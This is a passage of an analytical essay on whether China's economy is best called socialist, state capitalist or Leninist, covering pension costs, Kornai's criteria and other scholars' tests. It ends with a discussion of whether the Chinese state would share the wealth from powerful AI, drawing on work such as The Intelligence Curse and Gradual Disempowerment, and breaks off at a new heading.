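His first step would raise the monthly pension from the minimum of 163 yuan to 620, an increase of 457 yuan a month or 5,484 yuan a year. For 188.2 million pensioners, that would cost an estimated 1.03 trillion yuan a year, or 0.74% of China's 2025 GDP of 140.2 trillion yuan. The table shows the estimated cost of other amounts.

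| New basic pension (yuan a month) | Increase over 163 yuan | Extra cost per year (billion yuan) | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 183 (another rise of 20 yuan) | 20 | 45 | 0.03% |
| 500 | 337 | 761 | 0.54% |
| 620 (about the rural dibao level) | 457 | 1,032 | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 837 | 1,890 | 1.35% |

This estimate overstates the cost because it assumes that everyone now gets only the minimum, when many places pay more. Raising the average pension from 287 yuan to 620 would cost 0.54% of GDP. The IMF similarly estimates that doubling rural pensions would cost 0.6% of GDP a year.

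China could afford 620 yuan now. The pension rise would cost 3.6% of general budget spending, or less than a fifth of the IMF's estimate of industrial support. Some of that support is cheap loans and tax breaks, which can't be redirected to pensioners as cash. But the IMF recommends cutting industrial support by about 2% of GDP, which is well over twice the cost of the pension rise, so the saving would cover the rise even if only half of it reached the budget.

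The serious objection to a larger pension is its cost in later decades, because China is ageing fast. Bonthuis and colleagues project that pension spending will reach 11.9% of GDP by 2050, even after the recent increase in the retirement age, and governments find it very hard to cut a pension once people rely on it. But the higher retirement age should save 1.8% of GDP a year by 2040, which is more than a pension of 1,000 yuan would cost with today's numbers. Ageing is a good reason to phase in an increase and decide how to fund it, but steps of 20 yuan a year are too small, because they would take 42 years to reach 1,000.

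So the low pension is mostly a choice. Officials told the IMF that social spending should depend on economic development and sound public finances, and that jobs and better incomes would do more to raise consumption. Xi's warning that welfare breeds idleness may also play a part, but it hardly applies to old farmers, most of whom work through their sixties anyway.

The choice has become controversial inside China. At least nine deputies to the national legislature called for higher farmers' pensions in March 2026, showing rare discontent at a meeting that normally applauds the government's plans. The Star's *A rare debate about inequality* (2026) contrasts the small rise with the ambitions for AI, manufacturing and the military set out at the same meeting. A former head of the banking regulator and several prominent economists have also backed larger increases. The leadership has allowed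 the debate but has so far kept the rise at 20 yuan.

### What the state has done for the poor

Criticism of China's welfare system can go too far. Before 2009, most farmers had no state pension. The rural scheme introduced that year initially paid 55 yuan a month. China's pension and health schemes now each have more than a billion members, a considerable achievement for a middle-income country. If the government wanted to pay more, it would already have members' names and bank account details.

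Extreme poverty in China has fallen sharply. By the most conservative estimates in Mapping Ignorance's summary, the number of rural people living on less than $1.90 a day fell from 260 million around 1990 to 56 million in 2015. The government declared victory over extreme poverty in 2021, after nearly 100 million rural people had risen above its own poverty line. Incomes in the counties it had targeted rose from 12,588 yuan per person in 2020 to 18,627 in 2025, according to China Daily's *China reports poverty fight gains, income growth* (2026). The 2025 figure is still about a quarter below the rural average.

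It is hard to say how much of the fall in poverty came from redistribution. Most of it happened while the whole economy was growing fast, and people earned their way out through better harvests and factory wages. Naughton doubted that one could separate the effects of policy and growth, and noted that aid to poor counties misses poor people who live elsewhere. But the later campaign sent money and officials to places that had benefited little from growth, and few governments at China's income level have tried anything on that scale.

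The newer measures are small, but there are quite a few of them. Besides the childcare subsidy, the government is expanding free preschool education. Long-term care insurance had 309 million members at the end of 2025, though only 1.9 million received benefits that year. China Daily's *Plan aims to raise rural incomes over next five years* (2026) reports that a national plan for 2026–2030 promises higher rural incomes and better access to public services.

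### Welfare and the label

Xinwen Zhang applies two criteria for a socialist welfare state from the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, universality and equality of benefits. China does well on universality and badly on equality. This is a fair description of the welfare system, but it does not identify the economic system, so the 163-yuan pension does not prove that China isn't socialist. Zhang accepts that a country can provide universal welfare without being socialist.

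The world's most generous welfare states, such as Denmark and France, have capitalist economies. Bismarck's Germany introduced public health insurance and old-age pensions in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from the socialist organisations it was banning. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, which is closer to Lange's idea than anything in China. The Soviet Union had abolished nearly all private business by the 1930s but did not give its collective farmers a general state pension until the 1960s.

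## Which label fits: the tests and their verdicts

A farmer's pension of 163 yuan is weak evidence about China's economic system, and so is the ban on free unions, because socialist and capitalist governments have both done such things. A fact favours one label over a rival only if it is more likely under that label than under the rival. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. For a fact E and rival labels A and B:

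odds of A against B after learning E = odds before × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Here P(E | A) is the probability of finding E in a country that label A fits.

Some facts can be much stronger evidence than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 95% of command economies and 90% of capitalist dictatorships ban free unions. Someone who thought the two labels equally likely for China should move from 50% to 51% for "command economy" after learning of its ban. Now suppose private firms produce most of the output in 2% of command economies and 80% of capitalist dictatorships. Starting again from 50%, that person should move to about 98% for "capitalist dictatorship" after learning that private firms produce most of China's output.

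The strength of this evidence also depends on which system capitalist dictatorship is compared with. A country that workers really governed would seldom ban free unions, perhaps in 5 cases out of 100. On that estimate, a ban is 18 times as likely under capitalist dictatorship as under workers' rule.

Facts with a common cause also add less evidence than they seem to. A party that appoints the heads of the banks will probably also appoint university presidents and set up cells in companies, so knowing the first fact makes the others less informative.

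### Kornai's three features

The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who lived under a planned economy and became its best-known analyst, built a test on much the same principle. Kornai (2016), in *The System Paradigm Revisited*, compares socialism and capitalism as they have actually existed and admits only features that distinguish them. He leaves out repression, for example, because Franco's Spain was repressive and capitalist. Three primary features define a socialist system:

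- The ruling group is a Communist Party that enforces the dominance of public property and bureaucratic coordination.
- State ownership is the dominant form of property.
- Bureaucratic coordination, in which officials instruct producers, is the dominant way of organising economic activity.

In a capitalist system, by contrast, private property and markets dominate, and the ruling group, which need not be democratic, ensures that they do. Kornai expects six secondary features to follow from each type of system, though not with certainty. Socialist economies tend to have shortages of goods, shortages of labour, slow technical progress and low income inequality. Their firms have soft budget constraints, meaning that they expect the state to cover their losses, and buyers bribe sellers to get scarce goods. Capitalist economies tend to have the opposite of all six features, including sellers bribing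 buyers.

Private firms produce most of China's output and sell it mainly at market prices, so China looks capitalist on property and coordination, with finance and land as large exceptions. The ruling group is harder to classify. The party protects the state's hold on banks and energy, but it has also passed a law to promote private business. Kornai concluded in 2016 that capitalism had taken hold in the former socialist countries except North Korea and Cuba. By his count, the share of the world's population living under socialism had fallen from about 35% in the late 1980s to 0.3%, though the latter figure would be nearly a fifth if he had counted China as socialist.

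Mihályi and Szelényi (2020) do add it back in *Kornai on the affinity of systems*. They score China as socialist on the ruling group and as mixed (partly socialist, partly capitalist) on both property and coordination. On the six secondary features, they find it capitalist in four (plentiful goods, plentiful labour, high inequality and the direction of bribes) and mixed in two. Across Kornai's nine features, China therefore scores as capitalist on four, mixed on four and socialist on one. They then add eleven more features, find China socialist on ten of them, and conclude that the party's name for its system is right.

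The added features decide the result, and most of them would fail Kornai's rule for including a feature. They include one-man rule, media censorship, a collectivist culture and a currency that is not fully convertible, all of which capitalist countries have had. Several also share one cause, the party's monopoly of power, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. Others are better chosen, such as party organisations in workplaces and public ownership of all land.

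The first score also has a problem. The "partly" scores imply that neither public property nor bureaucratic coordination dominates, so the party can hardly be enforcing their dominance.

Mihályi and Szelényi date China's return to socialism to 2012. They class China from 1978 to 2012 as a capitalist dictatorship, like Iran and the Gulf monarchies, and group today's China with Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam. Yet state firms' share of output was nearly the same before and after 2012. The main changes were political: Xi concentrated power, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit. Mihályi and Szelényi also cite Kornai's 2019 article in the Financial Times, in which he regretted having advised Chinese reformers and compared himself and other Western advisers to Frankenstein. But the passages they quote concern repression and nationalism. Kornai had always called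 China a dictatorship, and a dictatorship can become harsher while its economy remains capitalist.

China does pose a difficulty for Kornai's larger theory. In 1979 he compared economic systems to package deals and denied that a country could pick only the parts it liked. He thought market discipline would not work on state firms because the government that owned them would keep rescuing them. Batson (2018), in *Why was Kornai wrong about the sustainability of China’s market socialism?*, finds part of the explanation in one of Kornai's footnotes. It allows an exception where a few state firms are surrounded by private firms in a capitalist system, since the state firms then have to behave like the private ones. Applying this exception to China saves the theory, but only by conceding that the surrounding private firms are capitalist. Kornai (1998) had warned in *The System Paradigm* that the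 approach has limited predictive power.

### Three more tests

Batson reports that in 1983 the political scientist Stephen White listed three marks of a communist system: a formal commitment to Marxism-Leninism, state or public ownership of the basic means of production, and a Marxist-Leninist party with a leading role in society. China clearly has the first and third. It has the second if "basic" means land, banks, energy and railways, but not if the word also covers factories and shops. The question seldom arose in 1983, when the main communist countries had nationalised most of both groups.

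Naughton uses a looser definition, meant to give a modern socialist government a fair chance of meeting it. He asks about four things:

- *Capacity*: does the government control enough assets and income to shape the economy?
- *Intention*: does it try to shape the economy towards the outcomes it wants?
- *Redistribution*: have its policies helped the poor?
- *Responsiveness*: does the system have some way of changing policy when the population's preferences change?

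China passed the capacity test. Counting social insurance, land sales and state firms' profits, the government controlled about 38% of GDP in 2015, according to Mapping Ignorance's summary, though tax and land revenue have weakened since. China also passed the intention test, because the party ties officials' careers to targets and writes hundreds of plans. The plans may achieve less than their number suggests. For example, China had already built 19,000 km of high-speed railway before the network appeared in a five-year plan in 2016.

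Poverty had fallen enormously but benefits stayed small, so China's result on redistribution was mixed. China failed the test of responsiveness because the party controls all political processes. Naughton concluded that China could not count as socialist until it came much closer to its own goals of universal social security, modest redistribution and a cleaner environment.

Xinwen Zhang rightly objects that capitalist democracies also meet Naughton's criteria. Denmark has a capitalist economy but passes all four tests, because it has a large budget, economic goals, generous benefits and elections. The Soviet Union, which was widely called socialist, would fail the test of responsiveness. The criteria are useful for judging whether a government delivers what socialists hope for, but not for identifying its economic system.

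Zhang instead tests China against four principles from Marx. People should have a secure means of subsistence and a claim to a share of the means of production held in common, equality should be high, and the state should be withering away. China comes closest on subsistence, with near-universal insurance and farm plots that villagers can use but not sell. It fails on common ownership because citizens have no right to the income of state firms. The 2021 central budget projected 128 billion yuan in dividends from those firms. It allocated 76 billion yuan for injection back into state firms and 20 million yuan for the social security fund. China fails the other two tests because inequality is high and the state is powerful.

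These principles are socialist, but no country has ever met them. The Soviet state never withered away, and Soviet citizens had no more say over investment than Chinese citizens do. Since every actual socialist state fails this test, China's failure doesn't show that it differs from them. The fourth principle is also too strict a test for a party that claims to be only at the start of socialism, since Lenin expected the state to last until full communism.

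Zhang's positive argument for calling China state capitalist is stronger. Markets for goods and labour span the whole society, and most workers sell their labour for wages. The state acts as both a capitalist in this economy and a landlord that charges for land and minerals. Its firms dominate energy and raw materials, which they sell to private manufacturers. The state therefore profits when private business grows, which gives it a reason not to abolish private business.

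### The case that China is socialist, or at least not capitalist

Chinese Marxists usually defend the socialist label with the party's doctrine of the primary stage of socialism, which makes the label depend on where the country is heading. Some whom Xinwen Zhang cites add that state firms hold down the price of essentials for poor households. Others point out that villagers can't lose their land to richer neighbours because they can't sell it, an arrangement the scholar Cui Zhiyuan has described as a kind of socialism of small proprietors.

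The best argument on this side is that capitalists do not rule China. In Marx's theory, they rule a capitalist society through the state, whoever holds office. In China they can't control the news media, turn their wealth into a rival party or stop regulators from breaking up their business plans. Zhang rejects the socialist label but provides evidence for this argument. In the West, business owners often press governments for austerity, partly because full employment weakens their hold over workers. Chinese officials have usually overridden any such pressure because they want to expand production, even where the investment earns little.

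But workers don't necessarily control a state just because capitalists don't. Zhang finds that the party draws its income and personnel from its own institutions and depends on neither class. David Schweickart, an American philosopher who has resisted the view that China is simply capitalist, says market socialism requires that workers control their conditions of work and choose their managers, and that society decide collectively how to invest its surplus. China has a good deal of public investment, but officials direct it, and workers don't choose their managers.

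The argument from direction also needs a reason to think the party will change course. *The revival of Marxism in China* credits the party with steering the economy through planning, state firms and state banks, yet finds capitalist exploitation and "grotesque levels of inequality" under its rule. A party elite that benefits from this arrangement would have to dismantle it voluntarily. Zhang cites a 1998 essay by Su, who suspected that leaders had only pretended to regard markets as temporary, to avoid attacks from the left. Su thought the promise that markets were temporary would still burden them. That is plausible, and it would explain why leaders keep repeating the promise without setting a date.

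### Capitalist, but of what kind?

Critics on the left often call China capitalist without qualification. Among the possible signs, Spectre's *Why China Is Capitalist* mentions China's membership of the World Trade Organization, its insistence that it is a market economy and Xi's defence of globalisation at Davos. These signs are weak. Cuba has belonged to the WTO since 1995, and any exporter has reason to claim market status because it makes other countries' anti-dumping duties harder to justify. The prevalence of wage labour and production for profit is much better evidence, since both were marginal or absent in Mao's economy.

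The economist Yasheng Huang gave this position its best-known name in his 2008 book *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics*. Xinwen Zhang cites him for the view that "socialist market economy" is a euphemism for capitalism, while Mihályi and Szelényi cite him for doubts that private property ever became dominant, because state banks and companies bought many of the shares when state firms were listed on the stock exchange.

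The two readings are compatible if "Chinese characteristics" is the important part of Huang's label. He admired the rural entrepreneurs of the 1980s and thought the state had later favoured large, well-connected urban firms at their expense. His label is weak because it leaves those characteristics unexplained. They could be state banks, party cells or family firms, and each would lead to different predictions.

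Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai, the political scientists behind the term party-state capitalism, accept that China used to be state capitalist in the ordinary sense, when the state used its powers mainly to develop the economy. They argue that the party now uses those powers, along with party cells and small stakes in private firms, mainly to guard against threats to its rule. Private firms do some of the state's work, such as supplying surveillance equipment, so public and private purposes are becoming harder to separate.

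The party also expects political loyalty from foreign companies. In October 2019 China's state broadcaster stopped showing NBA games after one team's general manager tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. The broadcaster gained nothing commercially, and a state that cared only about growth would have had little reason to provoke a large foreign business.

Unlike ordinary state capitalism, the theory predicts that the party will put its own security ahead of growth when the two conflict. The start of the campaign against technology companies fits this prediction, but its end fits less well, because the leadership relented once growth had slowed. Defenders can reply that a slump also endangers the party. That may be true, but if every concession to growth counts as protecting the party, no policy could contradict the theory. The theory is better at predicting where the party intervenes.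 Officials watch large technology and media companies closely and mostly leave small manufacturers alone, as one would expect if they were looking for political risks.

Grzegorz Kolodko, a former finance minister of Poland, argues in *Socialism, capitalism, or Chinism?* (2018) that neither old label fits China, where features of both systems have mixed to form something new. If China is socialist, he observes, it has ended shortages without giving up socialism, which Kornai thought impossible. If it is capitalist, it has thrived without democracy. The second result is less surprising, since capitalist South Korea and Taiwan also grew fast under dictators. Another drawback of a label made for one country is that nobody can check it against a second case, and Vietnam has much the same mixture.

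### The Leninist label

Batson prefers a word for the political system because he thinks labels such as "state capitalist" leave out what matters most, which is that a Leninist party governs China. He thinks this explains how China's economy differs from Western ones much more than technical differences in fiscal or monetary policy do. A word for the political system also groups China with other cases that scholars have studied for decades, while "party-state capitalism" describes an arrangement that the scholars who coined the term regard as largely unique.

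The main objection to the Leninist label is that it fits too many economies. It was true of China both in 1958, when the party was herding peasants into communes, and in 1998, when it was selling off factories. The label also fits parties with different aims. Taiwan's Nationalist Party reorganised itself on Soviet advice in the 1920s and later ruled the island through a similar party machine, but with private business and a fiercely anti-communist creed. Batson's term is accurate, but it needs a second term to describe the economy.

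| Who | What decides the matter | Verdict on China |
|---|---|---|
| Kornai (2016) | ruling group, property, coordination | capitalist, under a dictatorship |
| Mihályi and Szelényi | Kornai's nine features and eleven more | socialist since 2012 |
| White's three marks | ideology, ownership, leading party | communist if "basic" means of production are land, banks and utilities |
| Naughton | capacity, intention, redistribution, responsiveness | not yet socialist |
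| Xinwen Zhang | subsistence, common property, equality, withering state | state capitalist |
| Chinese Marxists | party rule, public ownership and long-run direction | socialist, at an early stage |
| Yasheng Huang | treatment of private entrepreneurs | capitalist "with Chinese characteristics" |
| Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai | political survival ahead of growth | party-state capitalist |
| Kolodko | mixture of both systems | neither |
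| Batson | party organisation | Leninist |

### Hard cases

A definition that works for China should also make sense when applied to other countries. The table below separates features that people often treat as one. "Key industries" means sectors such as finance, energy and transport.

| Case | Leninist rule | Official aim of socialism | Private firms and farms produce most output | State dominates key industries |
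|---|---|---|---|---|
| China today | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Soviet Union under the NEP, 1920s | yes | yes | yes, mainly peasant farms | yes |
| Vietnam today | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Singapore today | no | no | yes | in part |
| Norway today | no | no | yes | in part, above all oil |
| United States today | no | no | yes | no |

The Soviet New Economic Policy matches China in every column, which supports Batson's comparison, but China has moved further from socialism on ownership than Lenin did. In a 1922 message that Xinwen Zhang quotes, Lenin wrote that the Soviet state owned the land and "all the vital branches of industry" and had leased out only some small and medium plants. China has let private owners build some of its largest companies, including leading makers of batteries and electric cars. The Soviet case also shows that a Leninist party can end such an arrangement by force.

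Vietnam is the closest existing comparison. Its Communist Party began market reforms in 1986 that have lasted for forty years. Kornai counted the country as capitalist in 2016, whereas Mihályi and Szelényi count it as socialist. The same label should probably apply to both China's and Vietnam's economies, and anyone who calls only one of them socialist has to identify a relevant difference other than Xi's personal power, which is a difference between leaders.

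Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, has large holdings in the country's airline, biggest bank and telecoms company, and the state owns most of the land. That makes Singapore state capitalist on the modern definition. But opposition parties sit in its parliament, and its government has no plan to abolish capitalism, so public ownership of land is not enough to make a country socialist.

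Norway is an even harder case for tests based on public wealth. Its government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and a sovereign wealth fund worth several times the country's annual output, so the public share of national wealth is probably higher than China's. It also has free unions and generous benefits. Norway passes Naughton's test easily and comes closer than China to at least two of Xinwen Zhang's principles, subsistence and equality, yet most of its economy runs on private employers and markets. Both countries can correctly be called state capitalist, but the label leaves out most of what makes living in them different.

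In 2025 the United States government also took a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures and a move of the headquarters. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and became the largest shareholder in the rare-earth miner MP Materials. Huang and Véron draw the line between private and mixed companies at 10% state ownership, so Intel is almost exactly on it.

Private owners still hold most of American finance and industry, so a few government stakes do not make the state dominant. But if a government without a Leninist party also buys shares in strategic companies and demands vetoes, such stakes in China are weaker evidence of communism than they once seemed. China still differs in that one party, which cannot lose an election, appoints the heads of the state banks and oversees the courts that hear companies' complaints.

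### Which evidence discriminates best

Ownership is the best of the four kinds of evidence examined so far for deciding whether China's economy is socialist or capitalist, especially when combined with information on who sets prices and output. Private firms do most of the production in nearly all capitalist economies, but did so in almost no command economies.

Party control comes second. It used to be excellent evidence of a command economy, but China, Vietnam and Laos have weakened the connection. Party rule still makes a return to public ownership more feasible than it would be in Norway, but it is poor evidence of who owns a factory today, and we can check ownership directly.

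Welfare ranks third among the tests. Kornai listed low inequality as a typical feature of socialism, so China's wide income gap somewhat supports the capitalist label. How generous China's benefits are hardly matters either way.

Unions come last. The ban on independent ones would help to distinguish a dictatorship from a democracy, but both kinds of dictatorship impose it.

Which test matters most depends on the question. If the question is whether a country is under Leninist rule, party control is decisive and ownership is almost irrelevant. Unions become more useful here, but only as evidence against Leninist rule. A strong independent union movement would be good evidence of that kind, because Leninist parties rarely tolerate organisations they don't lead. If the question is whether workers govern, unions matter most.

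### Three questions behind one dispute

Much of the disagreement in the table of verdicts comes from people answering different questions, of which there are at least three. Kolodko notes that political scientists study how people gain and use power, while economists study production and exchange, and both use the words "socialism" and "capitalism" for what they find.

"State capitalist" is the best label for China's economy, and "Leninist" is the right one for its ruling party. The party's declared aim is socialism, followed one day by communism. All three statements are true together because they describe different things. "Party-state capitalist" combines the first two labels and adds a claim about motive, so it is a more specific form of "state capitalist" rather than a rival to it.

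Some disagreements remain after this sorting. China's economy cannot be both mainly socialist and mainly capitalist in Kornai's sense, and the evidence quite strongly favours capitalist. Whether the leaders sincerely intend to reach communism is also a factual question, but none of these tests measures sincerity.

The label should depend on what one wants to predict. Whether officials could force an AI company to hand over a model depends mainly on the ruling organisation, while who would receive the company's profits depends first on ownership and taxes.

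The verdict on the economy could change. If state firms came to produce more than half of output and kept doing so, that would be strong evidence that China was leaving state capitalism for something closer to its official description. More party cells or more frequent use of the word "socialism" in Xi's speeches would not be strong evidence, because a Leninist party can produce both without changing ownership.

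## Would the Chinese state share the wealth that powerful AI creates?

Under state capitalism and a Leninist party, China's government steers the country's biggest companies and can't lose an election, so it could hand out most of their profits from powerful AI or none of them. Optimists usually reason from the party's communism, and pessimists from the government's current budget. Other writers think that whether the state would still need its people matters more than either.

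The answer also depends on whether sharing means guaranteeing everyone a minimum income or dividing the gains equally. Suppose China paid everyone 1,000 yuan a month. For 1.4 billion people, that would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, or 12% of GDP in 2025. If powerful AI then made the economy ten times as large and the payment stayed the same, it would cost 1.2% of GDP. Nobody would go hungry, but people who lived on the payment would receive a tiny part of the country's income. An equal division of the gains would take the same share of output however rich the country became.

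### The hopeful argument

In the LessWrong discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a user called sammyboiz thought China was more likely than the United States to create a "fully automated luxury communism". The user argued that American productivity gains had gone to the very rich for fifty years and that AI would continue the trend, while China has its capitalism under control. Joseph Chu made a similar argument that October on the EA Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. He was replying to *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) by Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance and prefers an American lead. Chu wrote that the party is "nominally still a communist party" and would therefore be more likely, given a real chance of success, to spread the benefits of AGI fairly equally.

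Their argument needs four premises:

1. The party is communist.
2. Communists aim at an equal distribution of wealth.
3. The party would act on that aim once scarcity eased.
4. Nothing in the way power works in China would stop it.

The Chinese Communist Party is communist in that it is organised on Leninist lines and names communism as its final goal. China's economy is not communist, so any expectation that the state would share wealth from AI has to rest on what the party wants.

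The party wants less equality than the argument assumes. Xi rejects "rigid egalitarianism", and the state constitution makes payment for work the main form of income. If powerful AI did most of the work, that rule would give people little. The obvious replacement is Marx's rule for the higher phase of communism, distribution according to need, and machines that produce abundance would meet one of his conditions for it. But to adopt it, the party's leaders would have to announce that the higher phase was near. In Lenin's account, the state withers away once communism is complete, so a party that intends to keep ruling has a reason to delay the announcement.

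The claim about scarcity has some historical support. As China grew richer, the party extended welfare to the countryside. But it has so far kept most rural benefits very small, and Xi intends his warning against "welfarism" to apply to a richer China too.

Chu acknowledged that the argument could fail on the question of power, because the party might keep the benefits of AGI for itself. The result, he wrote, would be "techno-feudalism" run by the state instead of by private owners. The argument doesn't rule this out.

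Several plausible premises can also lead to a doubtful conclusion. If the party is certainly communist, and each of the other three premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. These numbers are only an illustration, and 80% seems high for the second and fourth premises. Even if a premise is false, the party could share the wealth for another reason, such as fear of unrest.

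Much of the argument's appeal comes from the comparison with the United States. Chu feared that the owners of American AI companies would own everything and that everyone else would live on a basic income that the owners could withdraw at will. The Chinese party can overrule its billionaires more easily than an American president can, but that doesn't mean it will share out their money. After the campaign against technology companies, the founders still had their shares, and the public benefited only from some fines and charitable pledges. The United States, despite its inequality, spends around a fifth of GDP on social benefits, far more than China does.

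### Jackson Wagner's reply

Jackson Wagner objected to sammyboiz's assumption that China is socialist and therefore willing to redistribute wealth. He granted that Xi seems to believe in parts of the socialist dream, citing common prosperity, the anti-corruption drive and the campaign against poverty. But he said that Xi opposes handing out benefits for fear of making people lazy, and that in recessions China prefers to subsidise strategic industries rather than consumers. He thought this might change if AGI generated enormous wealth, since the government may currently be afraid of what pensions and health care would cost.

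China has since introduced a cash childcare subsidy for families, so Wagner's description is slightly out of date, but the subsidy is small enough that the description still broadly holds.

Wagner argued that if AGI transformed ordinary people's economic position, American politics would probably shift very fast, and the United States might become a state that pays everyone a basic income and is capitalist in name only. He compared this to China after Mao, which adopted much of capitalism but kept calling it socialism. American voters would have a couple of chances to change direction before anyone settled the long-term future, while Chinese citizens might have none.

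This is a good reason to expect more change in the United States, but it does not show that the change would be towards sharing wealth. Americans have voted throughout the fifty years of rising inequality that sammyboiz complained about. The argument may also understate how much China changes without elections. In a comment on Delaney's essay, titotal pointed out that the worldview of Chinese leaders had changed massively several times in a century. Delaney replied that a superintelligent AI might let whoever is in power lock in their values. If he is right, the leaders' views when that happened would matter much more than the party's record of changing its mind.

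### The argument from present conduct

Pessimists can argue more simply that the Chinese state redistributes little today and governments usually go on behaving as they have, so the state and the companies it favours would keep most of what AI earns. This argument has the advantage of relying on budgets rather than anyone's intentions. The government has raised the minimum rural pension by 20 yuan a month while spending heavily on industry, which suggests that it gives industry priority over redistribution.

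The best reply comes from the doctrine of the primary stage of socialism, which puts development first and sharing later. On this view, a party that intends to pay a large pension in 2050 would still pay a small one in 2026. Other countries have followed the same order. South Korea extended health insurance to its whole population in 1989 and Taiwan did so in 1995, both after decades of fast growth and low welfare spending, so their 1970 budgets were a poor guide to what they would later provide.

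However, South Korea and Taiwan both became democracies at about the time they extended these benefits. South Korea held a free presidential election in 1987, and Taiwan lifted martial law that year. Politicians had begun to compete for votes, so the two cases support the claim that redistribution comes after development, but only for countries that also introduce competitive elections.

The reply also needs a date, because without one no budget could be evidence against it. The party has set two: 2035 for fair access to basic public services, and the middle of the century for common prosperity. If powerful AI arrives before 2035, leaders could say with some justification that they had not yet broken a promise. But affordability can't explain everything they put off. China could pay for a rural pension of 620 yuan a month now, for under 1% of GDP, and has decided not to. Anyone who expects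 the state to be generous once sharing costs only 1.2% of GDP should explain why it won't spend a similar percentage today.

The state's current behavior is therefore fairly good evidence of what it will do over the next few years, but weaker evidence of what it would do in a world with powerful AI, which would change both how much money is available and the state's reasons for spending it.

### When a state no longer needs its people

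Delaney thought the party would probably care enough about its people to give them some of the benefits of AI, but he was unsure. He told Chu he worried that once people are no longer economically useful, the state will look after their interests less, unless they keep political power, "which requires democracy". He would be more surprised if the United States let its people fall into great deprivation than if China did.

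In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. A state builds schools, for example, because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does the work more cheaply, schools and anything else that makes people more productive no longer pay for themselves. Drago and Laine add that competition between states would discourage generosity, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

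*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes three ways states depend on their citizens. Citizens pay taxes. They staff the police and the army, so they can refuse orders, and the government has to avoid enraging soldiers' families. They also write, interpret and enforce the law. AI could take over much of this work. Each ministry that automated a task would make the state a little less dependent on the public, even if nobody intended any harm.

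The tax argument applies differently to China, because the state relies on taxing companies and consumption and has never depended much on taxing wages. If AI raised profits and destroyed jobs, the state would collect more tax on profits and less on household spending. It would still have a financial reason to care whether people can buy things, at least until companies earned most of their money from exports, the state or one another.

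#### What oil states did with their money

The usual precedent is the rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil and so needs little from its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Oman shows that an autocrat with oil can do a great deal for the public.

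Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's government expanded public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

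Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 in the middle of a Marxist rebellion and had good reason to win people over. If they are right that autocracies share wealth when they fear revolt, that gives some reason to expect the Chinese party to share, because few governments watch for unrest so closely.

Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on this. The ruler would still prefer to spend the money on something else, could go back to repression once the danger had passed, and could use advanced AI to detect nearly every threat early and autonomous drones to put it down. They conclude that democracy is "likely a necessary precondition" for escaping the curse.

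Their last objection depends on timing. If AI takes most jobs several years before it can replace police officers and soldiers, the party will have a strong reason to pay, because during those years it will face a large, angry population and rely on that population's relatives to control it. If AI can handle surveillance and policing first, the reason will be weaker. China's unemployed would also have trouble using any leverage they had, because the party bans unions that it doesn't control.

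The oil comparison rests on weaker evidence than writers on AI tend to assume. Most published studies find that resource wealth makes governments less accountable, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only in certain places or periods.

#### People the Chinese economy no longer needs

China already has many millions of old people who contribute little to output or tax revenue. If the argument from usefulness is right, we would expect the state to pay them according to their power to help or harm it, and to some extent it does. Retired officials get the largest pensions and old farmers the smallest. Differences in contributions explain part of this gap, but little of the officials' advantage, because most government staff paid nothing towards their pensions until a reform in the mid-2010s.

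The campaign against extreme poverty fits less well. Its beneficiaries lived in remote villages, earned little and threatened nobody, yet the party sent them money and officials for years. Leaders wanted the prestige of ending poverty, and some may simply have thought it right. Leaders could still have either motive once powerful AI exists. Judging by the same two groups, the result would probably be a minimum that keeps people out of destitution but falls far short of an equal share.

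### Do elections change the result?

Voting gives people power even if they are not economically productive. Pensioners in democracies do little paid work, but governments spend more on them than on almost any other group, partly because they turn out to vote. If AI made everyone else equally unproductive, they could in principle use their votes to demand the same treatment.

Norway is the standard example of an oil state that shares its wealth. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. The order of events seems to matter, as it does with policing. Citizens are in a much better position to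 defend a claim they already have on the money than to win one after the state has stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would be enough. Voting might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out, until neither voters nor politicians could follow what the government was doing. If a government gained little from its citizens, rolling back their rights would also do it little harm. Delaney, who favours an American lead, called the risk of further democratic backsliding in the United States "very real" and thought AI could make it worse.

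Elections make it more likely that the state will share the wealth from AI, but they don't guarantee it. They give American citizens a way to claim a share, which Chinese citizens lack, and Americans would lose it only if the elections themselves decayed. In China, whether the state shares the wealth depends on the leaders' convictions and their fear of disorder, and AI could weaken that fear.

### What China has done about AI and jobs

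#### The courts

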